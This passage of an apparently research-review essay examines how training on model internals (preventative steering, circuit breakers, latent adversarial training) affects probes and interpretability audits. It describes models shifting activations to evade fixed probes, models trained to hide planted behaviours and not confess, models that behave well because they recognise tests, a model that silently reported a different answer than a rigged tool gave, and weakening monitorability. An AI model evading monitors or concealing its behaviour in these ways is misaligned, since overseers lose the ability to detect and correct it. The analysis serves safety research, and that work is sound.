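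Prompting can also suppress traits it doesn't target, and how much it does so depends on the training recipe. In a second 2025 paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues trained a model on answers in Spanish and capital letters, with the prompt "You always speak in Spanish." The model learned the capitals but kept answering in English. Grant and colleagues found that this prompt also blocked the capitals when they used their own recipe. When they used Tan and colleagues' recipe on translated answers, the model learned 98% of the capitals and none of the Spanish.

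The methods differ most on a model that already has the trait. Grant and colleagues took the model with an "evil" score of 91.7 and trained it on the heavy data again. Compared with further training without a defence, steering at ε = 2 lowered the score by 61.0 points, and prompting lowered it by 0.7. Steering at ε = 9 lowered it by 88.4 points, while prompting never lowered it by more than 1.6, regardless of the number of prompts. A milder model's score started at 34.3 and ended at 30.3 without a defence, 25.5 on average with a single fixed prompt, and 2.1 with steering.

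The toy model suggests why. If a is already 4, the model fits the data without a prompt that makes evil text more likely, so training doesn't push a in either direction. Steering with s = 6 overshoots by 6, so training pushes a down to −2, the same value it reaches from a fresh start. In the heavy-data experiment, too, the final score depended on the intensity and hardly at all on whether the model started out evil.

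Prompting prevents a new trait better than steering in some tests and worse in others. On Llama 3.1 8B, prompting did better, with an "evil" score of 0.9 versus 55.8 for steering, although the steered model learned more of the capitals. Kaczér and colleagues found the reverse on Qwen2.5-7B, where prompting cut emergent misalignment by only about 42% on average. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods in nine settings and found no clear winner.

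Prompting works poorly when a prompt can't bring out the trait. In three of Riché and colleagues' settings, the model refused to show the trait, lacked the ability, or followed instructions unreliably. Prompting was among the worst methods in these settings, while steering did well in two of them and the researchers' own method did well in all three. Their method trains a small set of extra weights to produce the trait, attaches them during fine-tuning, and removes them afterwards.

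Prompting can also hide a trait instead of preventing it. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) argues that a fixed training prompt can teach a model to show learned behavior only when something like that prompt is present. Riché and colleagues found that models trained with inoculation prompts could misbehave when the system prompt shared keywords with the inoculation prompt, or even negated it, as in "You are not a malicious, evil assistant." The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Don't Inoculate Everything* reports that more selective inoculation greatly reduces this effect. The method relies on examples that show only the wanted trait, repeated until they make up a quarter of the training data.

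Steering also has this problem. Grant and colleagues normally used the same system prompt in training and testing. When they tested with a different prompt, the steered model's "evil" score fell 28.5 points, from 33.3 to 4.8, while the undefended model's fell 6.7 points. So the evil that remained after steering depended on the training context, and a test in another context would have made the model look much safer than it was.

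On a benchmark covering sycophancy, deliberate lies, reward hacking and a choice between languages, steering matched or outperformed prompting at suppressing the unwanted trait. In most settings, the trait was also less likely to return when the inoculation prompt was used again. The results on emergent misalignment are weak evidence because the test had just eight questions and there was little misalignment to prevent. Even without a defence, only 1.4% of answers were misaligned after training on reward hacks, and 2.6% after training on lies. A rate of 1.4% could mean that the model answers one question badly 11% of the time and the other seven perfectly, and sampling more answers to the same eight questions wouldn't show whether the result holds for other questions. Kaczér and colleagues used the same eight questions in three formats each, but their undefended models gave misaligned answers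 up to 26% of the time, so there was much more to prevent. Riché and colleagues used 48 questions.

Inoculation prompting has a better record than preventative steering in reinforcement learning. In the mathematics experiment that steering ruined, a model trained with an inoculation prompt reached 91%, the same as a model trained with no defence. Riché and colleagues also cite a 2025 report by MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic that inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75–90% in production training.

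### Does prompting keep interpretability held out?

Prompting has a further advantage for people who accept the norm. The developer never chooses a direction in the model's activations, so a persona vector remains a held-out measure. With preventative steering, training at useful intensities pushes the activations away from the trait along the same direction an auditor might read, and they end up further from the trait than in the original model.

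Prompts change activations too, so the contrast between prompting and steering is not a sharp one. Grant and colleagues found that their "evil" prompts shifted activations at layer 20 in a direction with a cosine of 0.61 to the "evil" vector, which is very high for a space with thousands of dimensions. The prompts also reduced the training push along that vector from 0.0122 to 0.0023. Prompting therefore weakens the push that would have raised an auditor's reading, while steering reverses it. The reading is cleaner after prompting, but training has still affected the model along that direction.

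A developer who only wants to prevent emergent misalignment may not need either method. Kaczér and colleagues also tried mixing 5% of ordinary, well-behaved examples into the harmful data, choosing ones to which misaligned models assign much lower probability than an aligned model does. This reduced misalignment by 94.3%, nearly as much as steering, and the models still learned the narrow task. However, they gave more incoherent answers than the steered models, and each figure comes from a single run. The case for steering is strongest when a model already has the trait, since Grant and colleagues found that prompting could barely reduce it.

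## What do interpretability tools show after a model has been trained this way?

Training that changes a model's weights can also change its activations, so a tool built for the original model may not work on the trained one. If a probe finds less deception after circuit breakers, LAT or preventative steering, the model may be less deceptive, or the probe may no longer be accurate. Telling which requires measuring both the trained model's internals and its behaviour. Researchers have published only a few such measurements, mostly with probes.

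### How an old probe can fail

The toy deception probe has weights (0.6, 0, 0.8) and a threshold of 1. Before training, it scores the honest answer 0.5 and the deceptive answer 1.8. If training adds (−1, 0, −0.5) to every activation, both scores fall by 1, to −0.5 and 0.8, and the probe flags neither answer. But the deceptive answer still scores higher, so lowering the threshold to 0 makes the probe flag only that answer again.

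Training might instead shift the difference between the two answers' activations to another direction, such as the second entry, which this probe ignores. No threshold on this probe's output can then separate the answers, but a new probe that reads the second entry can. The layer loses the information only if the two activations become identical, in which case no probe can recover it.

Most studies measure a probe by its AUC (also written AUROC), the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. A perfect probe has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Shifting every score by the same amount leaves the AUC unchanged, so a probe can keep a perfect AUC even when all its scores fall below the threshold for raising an alarm. The AUC falls gradually as the difference between the classes turns away from the probe's direction. A turn of 60 degrees halves the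 gap between the classes' average scores, but this barely lowers the AUC if the classes were far apart to begin with.

### Ordinary training as a baseline

Probes often become unreliable after fine-tuning that doesn't target internals. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, to detect harmful prompts, high-stakes situations and personal information, and to distinguish unsafe requests from ones that only sound unsafe. Duan then kept the probes fixed, updated the models in twelve ways and ran 2,520 tests.

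| Update | Median change in AUC | Tests in which AUC fell by 0.05 or more | Tests ending with AUC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (storing the weights less precisely) | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with adapters | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| Fine-tuning with adapters on a quantized model | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

These changes in AUC understate the practical loss. Across all updates, the median AUC of the harmfulness probes fell by only 0.024, but the share of harmful prompts they caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 10 percentage points. In a small comparison, probes applied to the model's responses also lost more than probes applied to the prompt (0.082 against 0.030).

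Some probes were much more fragile than others. The personal-information probes lost at least 0.05 in 57% of tests, while the probes for unsafe requests lost that much in only 8%, even though some of the fine-tuning trained the models' refusals directly. Evidently, training a behaviour does not always disturb the related probe.

In most cases the information had moved rather than disappeared. Retraining the probe on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. Duan also tried repairing probes without labelled examples, by running the same prompts through both versions of the model and fitting a map from the new activations back to the old ones. In a separate set of tests, this recovered at least half of the loss for all 111 stale probes. Duan could partly predict which probes would go stale, but still recommends rechecking probes after every fine-tuning run.

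Two other studies also found that probes performed worse after training. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), training a small Qwen model to refuse harmful requests lowered the AUC of standard probes by roughly 0.08 to 0.10. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning on a coding reward. The score of a probe fitted before training and left unchanged fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the score of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792. Refitting recovered only about half of the loss, far less than in Duan's tests. The remaining drop may mean that the information was lost or that a linear probe can no longer read it.

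However, probes do not always go stale, even when training changes a model substantially. Developers often make small reasoning models by fine-tuning a base model on reasoning written by a stronger one. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes trained on the base model can still work on the fine-tuned model.

So a drop of 0.05 or 0.10 in a probe's AUC after circuit breakers or LAT wouldn't by itself show that training on internals had done more harm than ordinary fine-tuning. The result would need to be compared with that of a model fine-tuned for the same purpose on its outputs.

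### Models trained against probes

Wehner and Fritz made this comparison in their toxicity study by running both the preference training and the fine-tuning on toxic comments with no probe, one probe and ten probes. The preference training without a probe used a classifier that reads only the text. They tested three sets of probes: those used in training, two held-out probes from before training, and two new ones fitted to the finished model.

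| Training | Toxic responses | AUC of training probes | AUC of held-out probes | AUC of new probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences from a text classifier | 11% | none used | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Preferences from one probe | 14% | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Preferences from ten probes | 15% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Toxic comments, no probe in the loss | 38% | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Toxic comments, one probe in the loss | 35% | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
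| Toxic comments, ten probes in the loss | 35% | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

The "training probes" in the row without a probe in the loss are the same probes, though that run did not use them. Putting one of them in the loss lowered its AUC by about 0.03, and new probes worked at least as well as they did after ordinary fine-tuning. Wehner and Fritz think training lowered the scores of both toxic and harmless text, and that refitting the threshold would therefore restore much of the accuracy.

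Readings were worst after the only preference training that did not use internals. Wehner and Fritz suggest that learning from a probe's preferences encourages the model to keep the features the probe reads. This is hard to reconcile with their method, because the probe only scored responses the original model had written before training. After that, the loss depended on text alone, as it did with the classifier. Perhaps the pairs selected with the probe differed in ways the model already represented clearly.

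The result may also be partly noise. Wehner and Fritz ran each version once and warn that their measurements fluctuate. On the model trained with the classifier, the new probes did worse than the old ones, even though the new ones were fitted to that model. The model rarely gave toxic responses, so the new probes may have had too few toxic examples to learn from. If they were trained on 500 responses, as the original probes were, only about 55 would have been toxic.

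*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, the ETH and Tübingen study, found similar results in larger models and with stronger pressure on the probes. After training, new probes detected harmful text with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 for the original Mistral model and 0.89 for Llama 3. This was true even of models that had evaded a fixed probe and kept complying with harmful requests.

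The researchers plotted the activations to see how the evasion worked. The activations for harmful and harmless text were still separate, but both groups had moved in the same direction, until the harmful group lay on the "harmless" side of the fixed boundary. This uniform shift, also seen in the toy example, is an easy way to lower the loss because the loss penalizes high scores on every response, including those to harmless prompts.

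When the ETH and Tübingen researchers updated their probe throughout training, its direction turned by up to about 90 degrees, which they interpret as a sign that the model's representation of harmfulness had rotated. Wehner and Fritz's results suggest some caution about that interpretation, because many directions can separate the same two classes. Their ten toxicity probes had an average pairwise cosine of 0.25 (an angle of about 76 degrees), even though all ten came from the same unchanged model and differed only in their training examples. The ETH and Tübingen probes kept the same examples and started each update from the previous weights, so less of their turn should be arbitrary, but the angle alone doesn't show how far the representation moved.

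The team also trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, against probes for dishonesty. On a test that pressures models to contradict what they believe, its honesty score rose from 0.47 to as much as 0.75. On a dataset in which models had been told to deceive, new probes still separated honest from dishonest text with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99, as before training. Probes fitted to that dataset did worse on the pressure test, with an AUC of 0.73 before the model was trained and 0.69 to 0.72 after. Training largely preserved the probes' accuracy in both settings, but their accuracy on the pressure test was mediocre to begin with.

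New probes also don't establish what the finished model is doing. The researchers fitted and tested them largely on text that other models had written, so a high AUC shows that the trained model still represents the difference between harmful and harmless text when reading it. When one model answered a request about bombs with a harmless recipe, a new probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb", so the probe was at least partly detecting the topic.

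### Rerouted activations

Researchers have measured much less in models trained with circuit breakers. Zou and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B the opening words of a set of harmful instructions, as if the model had already begun to comply, and compared its activations with and without rerouting. The activations were similar at layer 5. From layer 10, the shallower of the two layers used in training, the cosine between them and their length both changed sharply. These changes began while the model was processing the supplied words, before it wrote any of its own.

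In one of the Mistral examples, the change came only after the model had started writing. A probe that reads only the prompt could miss this, but one that reads every token of the answer might catch it.

Zou and colleagues conclude that the firing of a circuit breaker can be detected from the activations. Rerouting may still break a probe, depending on which model the probe was fitted to. Suppose that harmful text has the activation (3, 4) in the original model and harmless text has (2, 1). A probe with weights (0.6, 0.8) and a threshold of 3 scores them 5 and 2, so it flags only the harmful text. Rerouting moves the harmful activation to (8, −6), while the retain loss keeps the harmless one almost where it was.

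| Probe | Harmful text before rerouting | Harmful text after rerouting | Harmless text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the original model: (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Fitted to the rerouted model: (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Another probe of the original model: (1, 0) | 3 | 8 | 2 |

The old probe now scores harmful text lower than harmless text. The new probe separates them by 9 points, three times the original gap, so harmful text has become easier to detect. The last row shows that an old probe can still work, because rerouting makes the new activation orthogonal to the old activation but not necessarily to every probe direction that worked before.

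Zou and colleagues' published comparison doesn't show which of these cases is typical, because they used their harmfulness probes only on the original models and not on any rerouted one.

An auditor might learn less from a new probe than from the old one, even if the new probe works well. It would show that the model is processing text similar to the circuit-breaker set. But if rerouting sends all such text to similar places, the probe could detect that the content is harmful and might no longer distinguish a plan for fraud from a recipe for a weapon. The closest evidence comes from the ETH and Tübingen models. Many of their responses to harmful prompts were disrupted text, which the researchers compare to the output of circuit breakers. New probes still detected harmful content in general, but the researchers did not test whether the probes could identify its type.

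### Refusal after latent adversarial training

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* compared how three versions of Llama 2 7B represent refusal: the ordinary chat model, one with embedding-space adversarial training, and one with the untargeted LAT method of Casper and colleagues applied at layer 4.

The researchers paired 100 harmful instructions with 100 harmless ones and subtracted the activations within each pair. They then used singular value decomposition to find the perpendicular directions that account for most of the squared length of these differences. If the only differences were (4, 0) and (0, 3), the first direction would account for 16/25, or 64%, and the second for 36%.

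| Llama 2 7B | Share of the first direction | Share of the second direction | Refusals after removing the model's own refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat model | 49% | 5% | 20.4% |
| Embedding-space training | 44% | 5% | 38.1% |
| LAT | 54% | 20% | 16.9% |

The LAT model's first two directions account for about 74% of the differences, compared with 54% for the ordinary model. The paper concludes that LAT makes refusal easier to capture with a single vector, but its figures support this only loosely because most of the increase is in the second direction. A tool that reads one direction would capture slightly more of the differences than it would in the ordinary model, but it would miss a second component that is negligible in the ordinary model.

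The last column comes from an attack on 520 harmful requests. The researchers computed each model's refusal direction at layer 14 and removed it from the activations at every layer. The LAT model then refused 88 requests, and the ordinary model refused 106. The 95% confidence intervals overlap (13.7% to 20.1% and 16.9% to 23.9%), so the data don't establish that LAT made the model more vulnerable, although the paper describes the LAT model as notably worse. Embedding-space training clearly made the model more resistant to the attack.

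Removing the refusal direction still disabled most refusals after LAT. LAT also gave little protection against this attack in Yu and colleagues' test on Llama 3. The direction can therefore still be used to change the model's behaviour, at least when someone recomputes it after training. The direction taken from the LAT model was also the most effective for attacking the other two versions, so the models must still represent refusal in broadly similar ways.

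Another measurement in the same paper seems to conflict with its conclusion that one vector captures refusal better after LAT. The researchers plotted activations at layers 1, 2, 8 and 20 along the two directions in which the activations varied most, and harmful and harmless instructions looked less separate after LAT. They suggest that refusal had become too complex for a single direction, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion.

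Both observations could be correct, because they come from different measurements. The plots show the directions in which activations vary most for any reason, including topic and length, while the decomposition uses only the differences between harmful and harmless instructions. Those differences could line up more closely even as the activations within each group spread out and the groups overlap. Neither measurement shows how well a probe would work, since a probe can use any direction that separates the groups, even one along which activations vary little overall. Fitting a probe to each of the three models would have shown this.

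### The "evil" vector after preventative steering

The clearest mismatch between a reading and behaviour comes from preventative steering. After removing the steering vector or the inoculation prompt, Grant and colleagues measured how far each model's activations at layer 20 lay along the "evil" vector. These models were trained with the same data and settings as those whose "evil" scores the paper reports, so the readings and scores can be compared.

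The original model's average position was −22.9. The negative sign has no meaning by itself because the activations are not centred on zero. Differences between models are meaningful, so the second column below gives each model's position relative to the original.

| Training on the heavy "evil" data | Position along the "evil" vector | "Evil" score of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | +5.7 | 91.7 |
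| Inoculation prompting | +2.2 | 31.6 |
| Preventative steering | −7.0 | 33.3 |

An auditor who had only the second column would conclude that the steered model was less evil than the original, but its answers show that it was not. For comparison, a model trained for one epoch on harmless answers to similar questions scored 0.0. The steered and prompted models behave about equally badly, yet their readings differ by 9.2, which is more than the gap between the original and undefended models.

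An auditor who used the reading to predict behaviour would misjudge the steered model. If the original model scores about 0, the undefended model gains 91.7 points for a shift of 5.7, or about 16 points per unit. At that rate, a shift of 2.2 predicts a score of 35 for the prompted model, close to its actual 31.6. A shift of −7.0 predicts no evil for the steered model, which scored 33.3. Two data points are a weak basis for a straight line, and the good prediction for prompting may be luck. But any rule that assumes evil rises with the reading, and that the original model's reading corresponds to almost no evil, will get the steered model wrong.

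The reading also didn't drift back during training. On a sample of 100 texts, the steered model's reading fell from −22.8 to −30.2 and stayed within 0.6 units for the second half of the run. The undefended model's reading rose to −16.8.

The offset arises because steering at this intensity during training pushes the model's own activations back along the "evil" direction, and they stay there after the developer removes the vector. The model can still learn some of the trait through other directions, so a measurement along that one vector can fall below its starting point even as the model's answers get worse.

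The vector still helps to rank models trained in the same way, however. Grant and colleagues also compared models steered with different vectors and at different intensities, and those with lower readings tended to show less of the trait. But the original model's reading no longer works as a reference point, and an auditor would need to know how some steered models behave to set a new one.

The researchers took these readings while each model processed "evil" training text, not while it wrote its own answers. A steered model might give a higher reading when writing an evil answer than when processing someone else's. The example also covers only one trait, one layer and one small model. Even so, the error makes the model look safer than it is, and an auditor could not detect it from the reading alone.

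The prompted model is a useful contrast because its training never used the vector. Its reading stayed between those of the original and undefended models, and so did its behaviour. A held-out reading should ideally match behaviour in this way, but this is a single case.

### Tools that these studies don't test

None of these studies fits a new probe to a model after rerouting, LAT or preventative steering and reports the probe's accuracy. For rerouting and LAT, they also don't report the accuracy of probes fitted before the training. Zou and colleagues had harmfulness probes and rerouted models trained on the same data, so testing the probes on the rerouted models would have been a short experiment.

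The studies here also don't measure what happens to sparse autoencoders after training on internals, or even after ordinary fine-tuning. A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that breaks each activation down into a few features from a very long list, which researchers then try to interpret. An auditor could use one to look for problems that nobody had thought to train a probe for. Because researchers fit it to one model's activations, it could become less reliable as the model changes, for the same reasons as a probe. Duan cites earlier work in which quantization damaged such features even though the model predicted text about as well as before. Quantization was the update that affected probes least.

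These studies also do little to test for deception. They check deception probes after training on internals in only one model, Qwen3-14B, which was trained against probes. After rerouting, LAT and preventative steering, the studies measure harmful content, refusal and character traits, all of which also show in a model's answers. They don't include a model that had learned to hide something.

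## How much is a clean audit worth after such training?

A developer can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much a clean audit should reassure them. The calculation needs three inputs: the chance that the model is unsafe before the audit (the prior), the share of unsafe models that the audit catches (the detection rate), and the share of safe models that it wrongly flags (the false-alarm rate). Nobody knows these figures for a leading commercial model, so the ones below are illustrative.

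### A worked example

Suppose the prior is 10%, the detection rate is 80% and the false-alarm rate is 5%. Of 1,000 such models, 100 are unsafe and 900 are safe. The audit misses 20 of the unsafe models and passes 855 of the safe ones, so the chance that a model with a clean result is unsafe is

20 / (20 + 855) = 2.3%

Now suppose the developer trains on internals, which cuts the detection rate to 30% and changes nothing else. The audit then misses 70 unsafe models:

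70 / (70 + 855) = 7.6%

A clean result used to remove more than three quarters of the risk, and now it removes about a quarter.

Statisticians express the strength of such evidence as a likelihood ratio, here the chance of a clean result from an unsafe model divided by the chance of one from a safe model. The ratio was 0.20 / 0.95 = 0.21 before the training and is 0.70 / 0.95 = 0.74 after it. Multiplying the prior odds that the model is unsafe by this ratio gives the odds after a clean result, so a ratio of 1 would leave them unchanged. A prior of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. With the ratio from before the training, a clean result lowers the odds to 0.111 × 0.21 = 0.023, which is again a 2.3% chance.

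The training can make up for the weaker audit if it also makes unsafe models rarer. The developer breaks even when

new prior odds × 0.70 / 0.95 = old prior odds × 0.20 / 0.95

The 0.95 cancels, so the new odds are 0.111 × 0.20 / 0.70 = 0.032, a prior of about 3.1%. The training would have to repair 69 of the 100 unsafe models just to leave a clean result as reassuring as before. Other inputs give other thresholds:

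| Prior | Detection rate before and after training | Unsafe despite a clean result, before | Unsafe despite a clean result, after | Break-even prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80%, then 30% | 2.3% | 7.6% | 3.1% |
| 1% | 80%, then 30% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 80%, then 30% | 17.4% | 42.4% | 22.2% |
| 10% | 80%, then 60% | 2.3% | 4.5% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 99%, then 90% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 1.1% |
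| 10% | 30%, then 15% | 7.6% | 9.0% | 8.4% |

Such training can do the most damage to a good audit. If the audit's detection rate drops from 99% to 90%, the share of unsafe models it misses grows tenfold, while a drop from 80% to 30% multiplies that share by 3.5. Training can do little further damage to a poor audit, so even a modest safety gain makes up for it. The false-alarm rate hardly matters. If 10% of models are unsafe, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% increases the share of passing models that are unsafe from 2.3% to 2.7% at 80% detection, and from 7.6% to 8.9% at 30% detection.

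The training matters much more when the audit flags a model. With the original inputs, the audit flags 80 unsafe models and 45 safe ones, so a flag is right 64% of the time. At the break-even point, a flag is right only 16% of the time, because unsafe models are rarer and the audit catches fewer of them. Staff may therefore learn to ignore flags even if the developer has broken even on clean results.

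The calculation also treats the prior and the detection rate as separate quantities, but training can lower both at once by repairing the models that the audit would have caught. Suppose it repairs only the 80 detectable models. The prior falls from 10% to 2%, but the audit catches none of the 20 unsafe models that remain, so 20 of the 951 clean results are wrong, or 2.1%. The developer has more usable models than before, but those that pass are hardly any safer. If the training had repaired 80 of the 100 unsafe models regardless of whether the audit could detect them, only about 4 of 935 clean results would be wrong, or 0.4%.

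### Misuse and misalignment

The break-even point makes sense only if the training reduces the same danger that the audit looks for, and often it doesn't. Jailbreak robustness protects against misuse, in which outsiders get a model to help them do harm. A clean audit is mostly evidence about misalignment, especially about whether the model is deceiving its developer. Circuit breakers make a model much harder to jailbreak, but they have no obvious reason to make a deceptive model honest. If the prior for deception stays at 10%, the developer won't reach the break-even point on deception, however robust the model is to jailbreaks.

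In the example, the chance of ending up with a deceptive model that passes the audit is 10% × 20% = 2% without the training and 10% × 70% = 7% with it. The training is worthwhile if the misuse it prevents is worse than a 5 percentage point increase in the chance of deploying a deceptive model. If the prior for deception is 1%, the increase is 0.5 percentage points. Two developers could therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether to use the training, because one thinks deception is ten times as likely as the other does.

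Audits can also look for dangerous knowledge, which is mainly a concern about misuse. Rerouting is a poor tradeoff for this purpose if the developer plans to release the weights, because even harmless fine-tuning can undo the protection. A clean audit of a rerouted model might therefore mean only that the knowledge is temporarily inaccessible.

When a developer trains a model to remove backdoors, the training and the audit do concern the same danger, since an audit for hidden behaviour should find a backdoor even if an outsider planted it. LAT made the planted backdoors in the 2024 experiments much less harmful, so it lowers the relevant prior. The training may also reduce the audit's value less in this case, because the audit may miss many backdoors anyway. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, which presents an Anthropic tool that translates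 activations into text, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) warn that a model may be unable to put its own backdoor trigger into words even when other interpretability methods can detect it. If an audit catches only 30% of backdoored models and the training halves that, the last row of the table applies, and the developer breaks even at 8.4%.

Trait prevention is similar. In Kaczér and colleagues' test, preventative steering prevented nearly all misaligned answers. The share of misaligned answers can't serve as the prior, because it isn't the chance that a model is unsafe, but a fall of that size in the prior could make up for a much weaker audit. However, Grant and colleagues' heavily trained model had a lower reading along the "evil" vector than the original model but gave far worse answers. An auditor who relied on that vector would pass every model like it. With a detection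 rate of zero, the break-even prior is 2.2%. Unlike deception, this trait shows in ordinary answers, so a developer can measure what the training achieved without reading any internals.

### What sets the detection rate

The fall from 80% to 30% is hypothetical. The real change depends partly on which concept the developer trained on. Rerouting acts on harmful content, ReFAT on refusal, and preventative steering on a single trait. A tool that reads the same concept is most at risk of becoming less reliable. Training on harmful content should degrade a deception probe less, unless the model's representations of deception and harmful content overlap.

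The value of a clean audit also depends on whether the audit tool misses the same unsafe models as the tool used in training. Suppose a developer trains against probe A until the only unsafe models left are those that A misses. The audit uses probe B, which caught 80% of all unsafe models before the training. B still catches 80% of the remaining ones if its misses are independent of A's, but it catches none if it misses everything that A misses. The useful figure is therefore B's detection rate among unsafe models that pass A, and its overall rate can be badly misleading. The angle between two probes can't replace this measurement. Wehner and Fritz's toxicity probes pointed in quite different directions, but they all detect toxicity in the same model and might well miss the same cases.

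Whether a tool works can depend on the layer it is applied to. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their tool on a deliberately misaligned model. At a layer just before the model's midpoint, the readings identified the idea behind its odd behaviour. At a layer two thirds of the way through, they identified some of the odd behaviours but not the idea. Rerouting changes activations on harmful text from about one third of the way through a model, so it may also change which layer is best for an audit.

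A developer can measure an audit's detection rate only by auditing models with known flaws. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models, each fine-tuned from Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. Some models learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents that describe it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess. An auditing agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, sometimes with an extra tool, and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.

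The agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs by conversation alone, but the rate varied widely between behaviours. It identified a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs and a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64. The best tool, which used another language model to write many text fragments for the audited model to continue, raised the overall rate to 58.0%. Tools that read or steer activations helped less. They raised the rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and given the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. They made almost no difference on models trained on conversations.

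The stronger training against confessing also penalized the transcripts in which a model had confessed. On models trained this way, tools that had helped the auditing agent with easier models often made it do worse. This training acted only on what the models wrote, so a developer can lose the benefit of interpretability tools without ever training on internals. The tools may not be the only cause, because the agent sometimes ignored useful readings or couldn't distinguish them from noise. But a developer who relies on an agent to run audits is limited to that agent's detection rate, even if a better auditor could find more with the same tools.

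*How to train your model organism* (2026) gives another reason not to assume that a detection rate measured on one set of test models applies to another. Its models have planted biases about race, gender or age, and an auditing agent found the racial bias most often and the age bias least. Audits that used only a model's answers succeeded much more often on models that tended to mention their bias (a correlation of 0.79). A benchmark made up mostly of such models would therefore overstate how well audits work on a model that rarely mentions its bias.

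A developer who uses circuit breakers, LAT or preventative steering would therefore need to give the same training to models with known flaws and audit those. The training will remove some of the flaws, so the developer would have to test the models' behaviour first and leave out the repaired ones. Otherwise the audit would seem to miss problems that no longer exist. The developer would also need safe models to measure the false-alarm rate. *AuditBench* measures only the detection rate, because every model in it has a planted behaviour. Twenty flawed models with the training and twenty without it would usually be enough to show a drop in the detection rate from 80% to 30%, but reliably showing a drop from 80% to 70% would take nearly 300 of each.

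### How much weight audits of internals carry now

How much a developer stands to lose also depends on what these audits contribute today. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the best public example, the natural-language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic used to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An NLA consists of two additional copies of the audited model. One turns an activation h into a short text, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. Training minimizes the average of |h − ĥ|², where ĥ is the reconstructed activation. This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, but in practice the text mostly describes what the model is processing.

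In the Opus 4.6 audit, NLAs mainly supplied hypotheses. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The readings suggested that it had identified the user as a native Russian speaker long before it answered, which led staff to faulty training examples in which only the prompt had been translated into English. In another case, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum when the correct answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The readings suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that, and a separate method that traces causes inside the model supported this.

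NLAs also helped auditors judge their behavioural tests, since a model that recognizes a test may behave well only for that reason. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of such recognition in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a rate of 26% on a standard coding benchmark and under 1% in ordinary conversations. When the researchers rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, the signs became rarer or stayed as common. The percentages are useful only for comparisons. On a blackmail test, the NLA readings showed less suspicion than the model expressed in writing, apparently because the researchers had sampled just 50 tokens from each long response.

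An audit test gives a rough idea of the detection rate. Researchers secretly trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to do whatever it believed its reward system favoured, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Auditing agents without access to the training data discovered this motive in 12–15% of attempts with NLAs and in under 3% without them, even when they had other interpretability tools. With a prior of 10%, a detection rate of 15% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, a clean result lowers the risk only to 9.0%. This probably understates the value of audits in general, because the agents had to find the underlying motive. An auditor who noticed only the chocolate would have failed the test, but would probably not have called the model clean.

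The readings also contain false statements, including invented details of the text that the model is processing. Themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur at several tokens are more reliable than claims that appear once. Describing each activation takes about 500 tokens, so reading every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. Anthropic tries to confirm findings by other means before fully trusting them. NLAs don't certify that a model is safe, but a developer who spoiled their readings would lose a good source of leads and a check on its own tests.

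NLAs seem to carry over well between fine-tuned versions of a model, though Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not study this carefully. Rerouting could cause a problem, because an NLA built for a rerouted model would start as a copy of that model, and the copy might break down when it had to describe harmful content.

Anthropic now relies on interpretability for more than audits before release. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December, lists the need for interpretability in current safety work as the first reason for the team's change of direction. The team has moved away from trying to fully explain neural networks and towards work that can help within 6 to 18 months, including monitors that read activations. Lindsey writes that improving, evaluating and deploying these monitors has become more urgent. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change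 a year earlier, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

The question is urgent partly because the alternatives are getting weaker. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a technical report published on 2 December by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before release, concludes that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 gives the main figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing out any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about 6 minutes.

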